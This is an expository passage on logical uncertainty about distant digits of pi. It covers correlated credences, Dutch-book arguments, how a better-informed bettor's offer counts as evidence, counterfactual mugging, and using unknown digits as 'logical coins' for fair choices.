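Adding 1 to π changes nothing after the decimal point, so π and π + 1 have the same googolth digit. A reasoner can give credence one tenth to each digit being a 7, but she must then also give one tenth to both being 7s. If she treated the digits as independent, she would give only one hundredth to both being 7s. A bookmaker could then sell her a $1 ticket on π's digit for 10 cents and buy a $1 ticket on both digits from her for 1 cent. The two tickets always pay the same amount, so he keeps 9 cents without having to compute the digit.

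Other links are harder to see. Suppose the digits of π from the googolth onward, read as a decimal fraction, are equally likely to give any number between 0 and 1. If the googolth digit is a 7, that number is between 0.7 and 0.8. Doubling it gives a number between 1.4 and 1.6, so the googolth digit of 2π is a 4 or a 5.

| Number whose googolth digit might also be a 7 | Credence on its own | Credence if π's digit is a 7 | Credence that both are 7s |
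|---|---|---|---|
| π + 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2π | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 − π | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11π | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the third row, each digit of 10 − π after the decimal point is 9 minus the corresponding digit of π, so a 7 becomes a 2. In the last row, independence is only a presumption. Nobody knows of a connection between distant digits of π and e, and the reasoner would have to revise the figure if someone found one.

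All five numbers get one tenth when considered separately, so checking her credences one at a time would not reveal a mistake. The links also determine how she should revise her credences when she learns something new. MacFie considers someone who knows only that the googolth digit of π is odd. She would naturally give one fifth to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. She should then do the same for π + 1 and be certain that the googolth digit of 10 − π is even.

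### Offers from someone who may know more

When someone other than the reasoner proposes a bet, the offer itself can be evidence about the digit. Suppose a stranger offers her a ticket for 8 cents that pays $1 if the digit at position 10^14 is a 7. At a credence of one tenth, the ticket has an expected value of 10 cents, but the stranger may have looked up the digit, since this position is within the published digits.

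Let q be her credence that he knows the digit. Suppose he would make the offer either way if he didn't know it, but only if the digit was not a 7 if he did. By conditioning on the offer, she gets a new credence in a 7 of

0.1 × (1 − q) / (1 − 0.1q).

If q, the chance that he knows the digit, is 0.5, her credence in a 7 is about 0.053, so the ticket is worth 5.3 cents. She should refuse to pay 8 cents if she thinks q is above about 22%. If he offered to buy the ticket instead, his offer would be evidence for a 7. With q = 0.5, her credence would rise to 0.18, so she shouldn't sell for 12 cents.

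The correction should be largest for digits that anyone can look up and smaller for the quadrillionth digit. The stranger would need a discovery that no one has announced to know the googolth digit, so an offer on it should hardly change the reasoner's credence.

He can also gain an advantage by choosing which claim to bet on. The chance that three particular decimals are all 7s is one in a thousand. But someone who searches the published digits can easily find three 7s in a row and then offer a bet on those positions. The same problem arises with Ganz's test, which π failed with 222 blocks but passed with all nine other block counts tried. *Does Pi Conspire?* (2024) calls the choice of 222 an "unseen thumb on the scale" and suggests that such an exceptional value needs its own justification. Even if the person offering the bet is honest, a reasoner should ask how many other claims he might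 have picked.

### A digit as a coin toss

Two people can make a random choice by using a digit of π that neither of them knows. They might agree that Ann wins if the quadrillionth decimal of π is odd and Ben wins if it is even. Such a digit is called a logical coin. Neither person can influence the result, they don't need a trusted third party to toss a coin, and anyone with enough computing power can check the outcome later.

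Philosophers and decision theorists also use logical coins in thought experiments. In Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", from 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. With an ordinary coin, you can say after seeing tails that heads was possible and that a policy of paying was good. If the coin is a digit of π, the other outcome contradicts arithmetic, and it is less clear whether you have a reason to pay. The answer depends on whether you should evaluate the policy with the credences you had before learning the digit.

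For an actual bet, Ann and Ben must both be ignorant of the digit when they fix the terms. It doesn't matter whether π is normal, or whether a mathematician elsewhere knows the digit, as long as neither of them can get it from her. To guard against a badly chosen position, Ann could name the position and Ben could immediately choose odd or even. Ben would have no time to compute the digit, and knowing it would help Ann only if she could predict his choice. Alternatively, they could each secretly write down a number and use the sum to choose the position.

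The type of digit also matters. The quadrillionth binary digit of π would be a bad choice because PiHex published it in 2000. Unpublished hexadecimal digits can also be risky, since BBP formulas find them with much less computation than decimal digits equally far out require. The check of the 300-trillion-digit record computed hexadecimal digits about 250 trillion places out in 6.14 hours. Someone with similar equipment could compute such a digit in about that time and cheat, so Ann and Ben would have to fix the terms faster than that.

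If two people use a digit of pi as a coin flip to decide who pays for dinner, they must also be able to learn the digit eventually. The googolth digit works in a thought experiment but not for this purpose. The quadrillionth decimal is more practical if they are willing to wait. The record for computing pi grew from 100 trillion to 314 trillion decimals between 2022 and 2025, and another increase by about the same factor would reach it.

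Ann doesn't need to be certain that Ben is ignorant of the digit. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that he knew it when he chose his side, her chance of winning is 0.98 × 0.5, or 49%. On an even bet of $50 each, her expected loss is $1. She might accept that to avoid having to find a coin tosser they both trust, but at a 20% chance her expected loss would be $10.
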